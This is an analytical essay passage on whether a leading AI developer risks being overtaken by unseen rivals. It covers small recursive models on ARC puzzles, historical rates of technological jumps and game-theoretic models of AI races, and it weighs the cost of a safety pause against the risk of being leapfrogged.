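World models would probably be useful first in robotics, where language models are weak. AMI could therefore succeed without overtaking anyone at the tasks Epoch's index measures. It would threaten a leader in language models only if understanding the physical world also helped with programming or research.

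### Small models that beat large ones at puzzles

Some researchers already present small systems as alternatives to large models. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a network with 27 million parameters (adjustable numbers) that learned from only about 1,000 examples. It solved hard Sudokus, mazes and ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The design copies the brain by working at several speeds. One part of the network updates quickly and another slowly, and they pass their results back and forth. The paper presents the design as a challenge to the established paradigm.

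*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which is simpler than the earlier model. It is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It keeps the question, its current answer and a kind of scratchpad, and it revises the scratchpad several times before revising the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to sixteen times, and during training it is corrected after each one. It scored 45% on the first set of ARC puzzles and 8% on the harder second set, compared with 40% and 5% for the earlier model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best large models when the second set came out, scored 4.9% on that set.

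Training the tiny model was also cheap. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports that it took four H100 chips a little over 48 hours, or about 200 chip-hours. That would cost about $400 at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 14,000 times as many chip-hours, though it can do far more. Jolicoeur-Martineau won first place for best paper in the ARC Prize, a contest built around these puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

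One might expect to see a tiny model beat much larger ones at reasoning shortly before the event Byrnes describes. But when other researchers changed one part of each system at a time, they found that much of the performance came from something other than the new idea. The ARC Prize Foundation tested the first model, and Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a public version of the second on 400 puzzles.

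| System and change | Score on the first ARC set |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical model, complete | 39% |
| Without the exchange between fast and slow parts | 35.7% |
| With one round of correction in training, not many | 19% |
| Tiny model, complete | 40% |
| One attempt per puzzle, without a vote among 1,000 | 29.25% |
| Stopped after the first of four cycles | 38.25% |
| With the wrong label for each puzzle | 0% |

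In the hierarchical model, the brain-like part added only about three points, while repeated correction during training added much more. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also notes that the gains may come mostly from running a network repeatedly, not from the hierarchy.

Each puzzle given to the tiny model has a label, and during training the model learns a set of numbers to go with it. Most surprisingly, when Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the labels with a blank or a random one, the model couldn't solve a single puzzle, though it still saw the same grids. They suggest that the label works like a key to a stored program for that puzzle. The model wasn't simply remembering answers, because the labels of the test puzzles didn't appear among the training puzzles. But unlike a person, it can't start on a new problem without a prepared label.

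About 29% on a first attempt is still remarkable for a model this small, and people continue to work on the idea. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (November 2026) cites about a dozen papers on related designs. Nobody has shown that such a network can learn language or write software. Byrnes would say, correctly, that a new paradigm should look like this just before it takes off, but unsuccessful ideas look like this too.

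### Whether the first version would need a large computer

In the longest reply to Byrnes's post, a commenter accepts that a new paradigm may come but disputes that it would arrive fully formed. Someone will probably have a poor version of the brain-like algorithm before anyone has the most efficient one. The poor version might need a thousand human lifetimes' worth of compute to match top experts. At $200,000 per lifetime, that would cost $200 million, which a small group couldn't afford. The commenter expects someone with a big cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

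Early brain-like systems might also work best in combination with language models. The brain doesn't learn by imitating trillions of words, but developers could still train a brain-like system on them. If that helped, the leaders' data and models would keep their value, and progress would be more gradual.

The commenter also uses go but draws a different lesson from it. By their rough estimate, a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much compute to get from the level of a skilled player to far beyond the best human. Both lessons can be right, since the program may need hardly any new ideas at that stage but still need much more compute. If ten chips could train a system as good as a skilled person, the next stage would take 300 to 3,000. Thousands of companies could afford that many, so the compute requirement wouldn't restore the leader's advantage, but a leader that learned of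 the method would have a good chance of finishing that stage first.

Researchers have invented several network designs quite unlike the transformer, and these roughly match it but don't clearly beat it. Other commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* disagree about what this shows. One infers that all the designs run into the same limit and that most gains come from scale. Another points out that the limit might belong to the whole approach the designs share, as Byrnes would expect.

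The transformer saved the most compute in large training runs, a precedent that favours the leading developers. A brain-like algorithm might behave differently, but developers with the resources to test it at several sizes would find out first.

### How often technologies jump

*Discontinuous progress in history*, a 2020 study by the research group AI Impacts, examined 37 technological trends, such as the power of explosives and the span of bridges. It counted a jump whenever one advance put a trend at least ten years ahead of its earlier pace. Ten advances clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, including the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures. Another 53 jumps were smaller or less certain. On average, a trend had about one jump of any size per century. This rate is probably too high for technology in general, because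 the researchers chose many of the trends after someone suggested they contained a jump.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Wheeled suitcases are a weak comparison, since few people were looking for them, whereas thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for better AI. The chain reaction is a better comparison because it depended on discoveries in physics, and Byrnes thinks the next paradigm may depend on a similar discovery about learning. But the first nuclear weapon still came from an enormous project run by the richest country in the world.

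The study is less relevant to AI than it looks, though, because AI moves so fast. If the effective compute of leading models grows about twelvefold a year, a thousandfold saving is worth 33 months of progress. AI Impacts wouldn't have counted that as a jump, but it would be enough to wipe out any lead an AI developer has ever had. The study is useful evidence against a leap straight to superintelligence, but it can't show that jumps worth one to three years of progress are rare.

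AI's own history is a better guide to those, though it is short. Since 2012, three changes of method have been large enough to reorder the field:

- In 2012 Sutskever, Alex Krizhevsky and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, trained a neural network called AlexNet on two gaming cards. It won the main contest in image recognition by a wide margin, and within a few years nearly everyone in the field had switched to neural networks.
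- In 2017 Google published the transformer.
- In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

AlexNet is the best precedent for Byrnes's argument. Three people built it with two consumer graphics cards, using a method that most experts had dismissed. The aftermath is less encouraging for small groups. The team published its method and Google bought its company about six months later, so one of the richest companies in the world soon had both the idea and the people.

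In 2012 only a few researchers took neural networks seriously, and no company was spending billions of dollars on them. Today anyone developing a neglected method competes with far more researchers, but most of them use the same approach. It is hard to say whether that makes a repeat of AlexNet more or less likely.

### Whether the leader's own AI would find it first

Byrnes considered the objection that AI agents will discover the next paradigm before people do. He expected language models to help researchers the way search engines and code libraries do, without becoming researchers themselves.

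That forecast now looks wrong. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Byrnes also cited the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, as an example of a problem that might have an elegant answer that no one finds for a very long time. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. So AI may now find an idea that people have missed for 160 years, and in this case a leading developer's AI found it.

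Faster research also means a follower needs a bigger jump to take the lead. Suppose a follower is 16 points behind on Epoch's index and both developers gain 1.6 points a month. A method worth a little over 16 points would put the follower ahead. If the leader first doubles its pace for a year and the follower doesn't, the gap grows to about 35 points, and the same method would leave the follower far behind. In practice the follower would speed up too, since it can pay to use the leader's public models for research. But the leader also has its unreleased models and far more chips to run them on, so it should still speed up more.

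A commenter on *Steve Byrnes's Shortform* suggests that AI researchers built from language models may be superhuman only at trial and error within the present approach. They would run enormous numbers of small experiments, and extra intelligence would bring steeply declining returns. If they could also step back and change direction, the commenter expects a new paradigm to take far less time.

METR's analyses can't settle this, because both measure progress with current methods. Its OpenAI analysis tracks pretraining loss, which is what pretraining reduces. A lower loss shows that someone has got better at pretraining, but the most promising ideas could still lie elsewhere. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is better evidence that AI can go beyond what people know, but a proof has a known target, and a computer can check each step. A new paradigm would probably perform worse than the old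 one at first, so an AI that judged its experiments by their scores might discard it.

The same is true of the people in charge. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often discusses AI, argue that the leading companies are happy to scale up for as long as it works, and would all start looking for something new as soon as it stopped working. One adds that a model that keeps learning is of limited use to a company that replaces its models every couple of months, since each new model would have to start again. If these commenters are right, leaders neglect other paradigms most when the current one is doing well, as it is now. That is also when a new method has the hardest time overtaking them, because the current one is improving quickly.

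Byrnes's second answer is that he doesn't much care whether AI or people discover the new paradigm, since the danger comes afterwards. But the difference matters a great deal to the fear of being leapfrogged, because the lead gets longer if the leader's AI makes the discovery.

### How likely a jump is, how large, and who would make it

Jumps equal to about a year of progress seem fairly common. There have been three large changes of method in fourteen years, or about one every five years, so a leader that paused for six months would face something like a 10% chance of one arriving during the pause. Three cases are far too few for a precise estimate. AI-assisted research could make such changes more frequent, but the easiest ones may already have been found.

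Most of those changes wouldn't come from a poor follower, since two of the three came from Google and OpenAI. If outsiders were still responsible for a third, the chance of one making such a change during a six-month pause would be between 3% and 4%. The outsider would also have to keep the method secret and scale it up before the leader noticed. That risk is real, but much smaller than the danger from another rich company.

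A jump of the kind Byrnes describes, which would make any lead worthless, is much less likely in a given year. Byrnes himself places it in 2030 or later. One commenter on his post argues that a new paradigm has become more plausible because training runs the size of a human lifetime are now cheap, but on those grounds alone would put the chance at no more than about 25% within ten years. Spread evenly, that is under 3% a year, including discoveries by the leaders themselves.

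The outsider most likely to make either kind of jump is probably a company like SSI, which has a few dozen excellent researchers, billions of dollars and a trailing developer's usual reason to try something different. Leaders know that SSI exists and roughly how much compute it is getting, but not whether its idea works.

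## Challengers the leader cannot see

Safe Superintelligence is a fairly easy rival to watch, because its name, backers and chip supplier are public. The premise that watching rivals can't assure a leader that it won't be overtaken also covers rivals that are harder to watch, including groups no leading developer has heard of.

### What a leader can observe

Big computers are the easiest to see, though even chip counts are rough. Amodei could only repeat unconfirmed reports of how many chips DeepSeek had. Hiring is visible on sites such as LinkedIn and hints at a company's plans. Released models reveal the most because anyone can test them, but they come late.

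That delay can make a lead look longer than it is. Suppose the best public models of a leader and a follower are five months apart, and each company has a private model three months ahead of its public one. The leader knows about its own private model but not the follower's, so it sees an eight-month lead when the real one is five. If the follower had eight months of unreleased progress, the two would be level, but the leader would still see an eight-month lead.

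Some outsiders see more of a developer's progress than its rivals do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about their rate of progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) suggests that such access could help developers hold back together. In its model, two firms can limit development to the pace of safety research, but each sees the other's models only after a fixed delay. If safety research advances at half the speed of an all-out race and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly races gets three months ahead before its rival notices.

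The delay matters most when the risk of disaster is moderate. However long the delay, the firms race if the risk is low enough and can hold back if it is high enough. In between, they can hold back only if the delay is short, so an evaluator that reports on unreleased models makes restraint possible in more cases. Inspectors could do the same for a pause agreed between countries, which Gan (2026) models in *Agreements Have a Clock*.

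But an evaluator can only visit companies that let it in, so a leader still can't see a secretive rival's ideas or tell whether an unknown group exists. This matters less if a new method works only in very large training runs, because the group that finds it will need a very large computer, which the leader has a good chance of noticing. Only a method that needs little compute both to discover and to use, like the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes imagines, would give the leader no such chance.

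### Fifty obscure groups

Suppose fifty obscure groups are looking for such a method. Each has a 0.1% chance a year of a decisive find, meaning one that would put it ahead of a leader that had spent half its lead on safety. If the groups' chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

or 4.9%, which is about one decisive find every twenty years.

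Real groups read the same papers and use the same tools, so they tend to succeed or fail together. This lowers the chance that at least one succeeds, compared with independent groups. The table shows how much the result depends on this correlation and on the chance guessed for each group.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one decisive find in a year |
|---|---|
| Fifty independent groups, 0.1% each | 4.9% |
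| Ten approaches with five groups each, and groups on the same approach succeed or fail together | 1.0% |
| All fifty groups succeed or fail together | 0.1% |
| Fifty independent groups, 0.01% each | 0.5% |
| Fifty independent groups, 1% each | 39.5% |

Hardly anyone can tell intuitively whether a small group's chance of making a decisive find in a year is closer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, but the first figure gives ten times as many expected finds as the second. It is also easy to apply the same guess to more and more groups. If 10,000 small teams and lone researchers each had a 0.1% chance, we would expect ten decisive finds a year, which plainly doesn't happen.

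Since 2012, no obscure group has overtaken the leading developers with a discovery it kept secret. AlexNet came closest, but its inventors published their method. If the yearly chance of such an upset had been 39.5%, the chance of fourteen years without one would be about 1 in 1,100. At 4.9% it would be about even, and at 0.5% fourteen years without a case would be very likely. This rough check is strong evidence against the highest guess but can't distinguish between the other two.

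The leader may also have the idea already, or be close to finding it. If it would have found four in five of these methods in time, the 4.9% falls to about 1%. If half of the remaining methods would have overtaken the leader even with its full lead, spending half the lead on safety adds only about 0.5 percentage points a year to the chance of being overtaken, for as long as the lead stays short.

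### Whether knowing more makes a race safer

Learning more about its rivals might remove a leader's remaining doubt, but it can also make the race more dangerous, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI works with probability 0.8 and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little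 by skimping on safety.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, then for a given enmity *e*, the winner's safety depends only on the gap between the top two. The top team chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by *e*, or full safety if the gap is larger than *e*. At that level, the second team gains nothing by cutting its own precautions to win. With an enmity of 1 and capabilities of 2.0 and 1.7, the winner's safety is 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster.

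If the same two teams each know only their own capability, each sets its safety level to its capability divided by 1 + *e*. The stronger team then takes every precaution, and the weaker one chooses a safety level of 0.85. The stronger team still wins, and there is no disaster. The table gives the average risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Teams know nothing, even about themselves | Each team knows only its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
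|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak already has an even chance of winning, and it would bear the consequences of its poor precautions if it won.

The other two columns differ because the winner is reckless for different reasons. When teams know only their own capability, strong teams are careful, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When teams also know each other's capabilities, the winner is reckless whenever the top two are close, however strong they are. As skill becomes more important, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. Public knowledge is safer only when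 enmity is fairly low and skill doesn't count for much.

In the model, imagined rivals can also make a leader less careful. With an enmity of 1, a team with a capability of 2 that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities takes every precaution (a safety level of 1) against one rival, but chooses a safety level of only 0.4 against four. If a leader with one rival wrongly believed it had three more, it would drop more than half its precautions. This exaggerates the effect of obscure groups, because the model assumes that every unseen rival is as likely to be strong as the leader is.

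Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model of two countries, the higher score doesn't always win, and a number *m*, which they call decisiveness, measures how much a better score helps. If the countries' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

If the two countries are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 73% when *m* is 10, but only to 52.5% when *m* is 1.

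They found that complete ignorance is never more dangerous than knowing only one's own capability. In their main example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness, *m*, is below about 6, and private knowledge is safer above that, though the threshold varies with the example. When small differences decide the race, two countries that know they are close both cut corners. When luck matters more, cutting corners gains little, and public knowledge mostly helps by showing countries that are far behind that they needn't race. With the same values for skill and enmity, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the better score always wins, give a risk of 49.5% whether knowledge is public or private.

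If an obscure group with a lucky idea could win the race, then the race has low decisiveness, which is when the leader gains least from cutting corners. The argument for racing against such a group depends on luck being strong enough to overturn a wide lead and on a little extra speed making a real difference to the odds, and these two conditions are in tension.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of hidden capabilities with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping that the United States would give up. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, when it had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The Americans kept building anyway and had more than 1,000 by 1965.

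In the space race, public knowledge of a rival's progress had the effect the models predict for close rivals. The United States underestimated Soviet progress and didn't hurry until the Soviets launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

The missile race also shows how much it matters whether a country believes it is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which players' positions in an AI race affected how often they chose unsafe development, while their general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. A leader that imagines a hidden rival ahead of it might behave like a player who is behind.

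### What a rival's silence means

Secrecy also affects how long developers wait before they act. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models two firms that secretly improve their inventions at random times. Either firm can patent at any time, which ends the race and leaves the other worse off. A firm patents once the value of its invention passes a threshold, which falls over time. The longer a rival has been quiet, the more improvements it has probably made, and the sooner it is likely to patent.

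Suppose each firm makes one improvement a year on average, worth $1 million on average. The loser gets nothing, interest is 10% a year, and research costs nothing. A firm that knows its rival has only just started would wait to patent until its invention was worth about $10 million. Waiting another year would then cost $1 million in interest, as much as the firm could expect to gain. If the rival had gone a very long time without patenting, the firm would patent at about $0.9 million, because it would expect the rival to patent at its next improvement.

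Secret races still last longer on average than public ones. When firms can see each other's progress, each tries to patent just before the other, so both patent early. The comparable step for an AI developer is releasing a new model. By this reasoning, a developer has more time for testing when it can't see its rival than when it can, though that time shrinks the longer the rival stays silent. The patent-race model assumes that the speed of research is fixed, so it can't show whether a nervous developer would also work faster.

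In that model, each firm knows that it has a rival. *Potential competition in preemption games* (Bobtcheff and Mariotti, 2012) comes closer to the case of an unknown challenger. Each player gets an idea at a random, secret time, and learns that it had a rival only after the rival has won. How long a player waits therefore depends on how often rivals appear.

One of their examples is a market with room for only one firm. Entering costs $100 million, interest is 10%, and a firm already in the market would earn $3 million a year, growing 5% a year. With no possible rival, the firm would do best to enter after 24 years. If it were certain that a rival was ready to enter, it would have to enter after about 10 years, when it would only break even. If rivals are rare, it waits almost as long as it would with none.

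Bobtcheff and Mariotti also give a rule for when to stop waiting. After a certain date, the chance per year that a rival appears exceeds the rate at which waiting makes the idea more valuable, so a player moves as soon as it has an idea. For the fifty groups, where that chance is 4.9% a year, a developer following the rule could keep testing a new model as long as testing raised the value of the release by more than 4.9% a year.

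That assumes a developer that comes second loses only the value of its own release. If the loss were ten times as large, testing would have to add about 49% a year. An unseen rival with a small chance of success is a strong reason to hurry only if losing to it would be catastrophic.

### A fear that no lead can refute

The main objection to fearing unknown rivals is that no lead could ever end the fear, so a leader that acted on it would have to race forever. A known rival can fall so far behind that the leader stops worrying about it, but nobody knows how far behind an unknown one is. Even a leader ten years ahead could worry that someone has an idea worth eleven. Hearing nothing about such a rival wouldn't reassure the leader either, because the rival might be well hidden.

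The same argument also supports slowing down, because the leader's newest model might have a dangerous flaw that no test has found, and testing can't completely rule that out. A developer that hurries because of unseen rivals but worries less about unseen flaws needs a reason to think the rivals are the bigger danger.

Fear of a hidden programme can be reasonable, as it was for the scientists who built the first atomic bomb. They didn't know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. But they feared a particular country with known scientists, so evidence could eventually settle the question. Even so, Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

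The best reply to the objection is that a leader can estimate the chance of being overtaken by a hidden rival without proving that none exists. It can then weigh the chance added by a pause against the safety gained, as it would with a known rival. Suppose a pause would cut the chance of a disaster by two percentage points, being overtaken would be as bad as a disaster, and the leader would need two years to rebuild its lead. The pause is worthwhile if it adds 0.5 percentage points a year to the chance of being overtaken, but not if it adds 4.9. Both figures come from the fifty-groups example, so the reply works in principle, but a rough estimate may not be precise enough to decide whether to pause.

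New evidence can improve the estimate, including evidence that no group has found anything yet. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a cheap, decisive method is within reach. If it is, each of the fifty groups has a 1% chance of finding it each year, and if it isn't, they have none. Each group's overall chance is still 0.1% in the first year, but every year without a find makes it less likely that such a method is within reach.

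| Years without a decisive find | Chance of one in the next year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 0.9% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.03% |

Silence was alarming in the patent race because the rival certainly exists and keeps making progress. With obscure groups, silence is reassuring because the main doubt is whether a small group can find a decisive method at all, so the table is probably a better guide than the patent race. But the table assumes that the groups' chances stay the same. Chips keep getting better, and a small group can now pay for research help from some of the best AI models, so the quiet years before 2026 should count for less than the table suggests.

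A leader should worry more if a small group's result holds up when other researchers enlarge the system and try it on general tasks. The tiny puzzle-solving networks haven't yet passed that test. The leader should also worry if well-known researchers suddenly stop publishing, as American physicists did around 1940 when a nuclear bomb began to look possible. It should worry less if the results of promising small systems turn out to have an ordinary explanation, or if its own AI systems search through neglected methods and find nothing useful.

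The most useful evidence is probably in the leading companies' own records. Each company could count how often an outside paper or model contained something valuable that its researchers didn't already have, and how long they took to adopt it. The company would have good reason to take hidden groups seriously if this happened every few months, but much less if it happened once in five years. Outsiders can't do this count because the companies don't publish their methods, so they can't easily check a leader's claim that unknown rivals are a reason to hurry.

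## Whether going faster protects the leader

Even if a rival, known or unknown, could overtake a leader, the leader has reason to go faster only if losing the lead would seriously harm it and going faster would reduce the risk of being overtaken more than its other options would.

### What the leader would lose

The worst way to lose an AI race is to lose it permanently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a technological lead large enough for complete world domination a *decisive strategic advantage*. People who want their country to win the race usually fear that a hostile country will get one.

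Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work, is enough to dominate rivals. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Advocates of racing assume that an AI that reaches a certain level can dominate everyone below it, even a rival one level down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think domination may need a much bigger gap, such as level 30 against level 15.

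A developer that has just leapfrogged the field is badly placed to open such a gap. It is a level or two ahead, it probably has fewer chips than the developer it passed, and its advantage lasts only until others learn the method. The old leader's government could also steal the winning model. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, most observers put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means withstanding a determined attack by a powerful state. The government could also sabotage the winner's data centres or threaten to bomb them. These options make permanent domination less likely, but some could start a war.

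*Decisive Economic Advantage* describes 4,000 simulations of two competing blocs, one of which starts ahead. In 40% to 60% of them, the leading bloc's income reached 100 times the other's and the gap was still growing. When AI that speeds up AI research drove the gap, this took about ten years in the median case, and sometimes only three. That feedback was involved in 96% of the runaway leads, and the leading bloc pulled away without it in only 82 of the 4,000 runs.

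In the simulations, the trailing bloc could respond by choking off the leader's research and growth. When it waited until the income gap was fivefold, this prevented a runaway lead in over 90% of the cases without the research feedback, but in only 12% of the cases with it. So whether the loss is permanent depends mostly on whether AI research starts to accelerate itself, and how fast. The simulations are less informative about a poor developer that jumps ahead, because it would have less compute to exploit the feedback.

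*Against racing to AGI* also considers how rivals react. Suppose two countries each score 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone scores 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score when both race from 2 to 1, because of the added risk of catastrophe, and the lone racer's score from 4 to 3, because of the doubts about domination. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but still scores 1 instead of 0 by racing if its rival races.

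They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. Some evidence supports this. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done. But this reply does little to answer the fear of being leapfrogged, because a group that nobody has noticed may be looking for a new method whether or not the leader slows down.

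The size of the loss also depends on who overtakes whom. The public may hardly notice if OpenAI passes Anthropic, but a careless group that jumps ahead might cause the accident the leader was trying to avoid.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a rival has a constant 3% chance per year of making a jump so large that it overtakes the leader, however far ahead the leader is. The leader needs three more years to reach its goal, which might be the point where nobody can catch it. The chance that a rival gets past it first is

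1 − exp(−0.03 × 3) ≈ 8.6%

If the leader spends an extra year on safety, it is exposed for four years:

1 − exp(−0.03 × 4) ≈ 11.3%

The year's delay raises the leader's chance of being overtaken by 2.7 percentage points. The size of the lead doesn't appear in the calculation, so the increase is the same for a leader ten years ahead as for one a month ahead. This is the most extreme version of the claim that even a wide lead is no protection. Yet the added risk is fairly low, so the calculation doesn't show that the leader has no room to slow down. Hurrying also gains little, since a leader that cut corners and finished in two years would still face a 5.8% chance of being overtaken.

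The leader has to weigh the 2.7 points against the accident risk that a year of safety work would remove. Let an accident count as a loss of 1 and being overtaken as a loss of *W*. If *p* is the chance of being overtaken first and *A* is the chance of an accident if the leader gets there, the expected loss is

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*A*

The table shows how much a year of safety work must cut the accident risk to be worthwhile, if that risk starts at 10%.

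| Loss from being overtaken, compared with an accident (*W*) | Cut needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A quarter as bad | 0.5 |
| Half as bad | 1.2 |
| Equally bad | 2.7 |
| Twice as bad | 5.8 |
| Four times as bad | More than the whole 10 |

Someone who thinks being overtaken is several times worse than an accident should race even if safety work is very effective. That view is hard to defend if the accident is human extinction, but easier if the accident would be local and the rival is a dictatorship.

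There is no good measurement of what a year of safety work achieves. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes scenarios and plans for advanced AI. The group put the risk of catastrophe at 75% if developers go at full speed through the period in which AI takes over AI research, and at 40% if regulators require a convincing case for safety. The paper treats the second figure as the result of a 12-month pause for safety research. By these estimates, the pause removes 35 percentage points of risk in exchange for 2.7 points.

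Readers who find 75% absurd can put a lower initial risk into the paper's model. Risk compounds in the model, and a pause leaves about 37% of the accumulated total. An initial risk of 25% would fall to about 10%, and one of 5% to about 1.9%. If being overtaken is as bad as an accident, a year's pause is worthwhile whenever the initial risk is above roughly 5%. But if a year of safety work removed only a tenth of the accumulated risk, the initial risk would have to be above about 26% for the pause to be worthwhile.

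So the productivity of safety research matters at least as much as the odds of a leapfrog. Advocates of racing often say that researchers can learn to make powerful AI safe only by working with powerful AI, so a pause would be mostly wasted. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to do safety work on each generation of models. They add that tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails them. Both points seem right, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't quantify either.

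### When jumps vary in size

Real jumps aren't all large enough to erase any lead. A new method might be worth three months of the leader's progress or thirty.

Suppose jumps follow an exponential distribution with a mean of six months. About 37% of them would overtake a leader six months ahead, and 1.8% would overtake one 24 months ahead. If the distribution instead has a heavy tail, with a 1/*G* chance that a jump exceeds *G* months, 17% of jumps would overcome a six-month lead and 4% a 24-month lead. With a five-year lead, the chance that a jump overtakes the leader is 1 in 22,000 under the exponential distribution and 1 in 60 under the heavy-tailed one.

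These distributions are only illustrations. People who disagree about whether a wide lead protects anyone mostly disagree about the tail, and AI's history is too short to settle the question.

The next table shows what the leader loses by pausing for 12 months under each assumption. A rival makes a secret jump once every five years on average, the goal is three years away at the leader's normal pace, and the follower keeps moving at that pace during the pause. The leader copies any jump too small to overtake it, so small jumps don't add up.

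| Lead before the pause | Exponential: no pause | Exponential: with pause | Heavy tail: no pause | Heavy tail: with pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1% | 8.9% | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| 3 years | 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| 5 years | 0.003% | 0.02% | 1.0% | 1.6% |

If jump sizes follow an exponential distribution, large jumps are very rare, and a leader five years ahead can pause for a year at almost no risk. If the distribution has a heavy tail, the same leader always faces some risk of being overtaken, but a pause adds only about 0.6 percentage points to it. With a two-year lead, the pause adds less risk under the heavy tail (3.5 points) than under the exponential (7.8), because a larger share of the jumps big enough to overtake a pausing leader would have overtaken it without the pause.

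People who fear enormous jumps are therefore right to worry, but they may overestimate how much reason this gives them to hurry. A leader should be most reluctant to pause when its lead is about the same size as a typical jump. The leading American companies are in that position today, since each is at most a few months ahead of the next.

### When followers catch up smoothly

Gan's model of two countries has no sudden jumps, and a leader in it has more room to slow down. The follower advances in two ways:

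follower's progress per month = its own research + *δ* × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion. Each month, the follower gains a fixed share *δ* of the knowledge that the leader has and it lacks. Using estimates by the AI Futures Project, Gan starts the follower six months behind and assumes that it would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. To fit both numbers, diffusion has to close about 10.6% of the gap each month and supply 81% of the follower's initial progress.

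Catching up takes twice as long as the lead because the follower runs out of things to copy. Suppose that at first it covers 0.8 months of the leader's normal progress each month by copying and 0.2 by its own research. When it has closed half the gap, copying supplies only 0.4, and its speed falls from 1.0 to 0.6. Just before it draws level, it has only its own 0.2. (In the full model its own research also speeds up, as its compute grows and its AI improves.)

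The 81% is inferred from two rough guesses and is sensitive to them. In a simplified version of the model, if the follower started four months behind instead of six and still needed 12 months, diffusion would supply 94% of its progress. If it started eight months behind, diffusion would supply 58%.

A leader can slow down and keep its lead as long as it still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's example, at equal capability, the follower's own research runs at 13.1% of the leader's full speed. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the leader could match that with 1.7% of the compute it uses for capability research at full speed. That is about 0.86% of its total compute, instead of the usual 50%. With only 0.5%, it would lose the lead after about 20 months.

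Racing also speeds up the follower, because the follower learns mostly from the leader's discoveries. In the simplified version, diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap each month, and the gap is stable at six months when the leader moves at normal speed. If the leader doubles its speed, the gap widens until copying brings the follower 1.8 months of normal-speed progress every month, which happens when the gap reaches 13.5 months of such progress. The leader now covers that distance in 6.75 months, so doubling its speed has lengthened its lead by about three weeks, and the follower also moves twice as fast.

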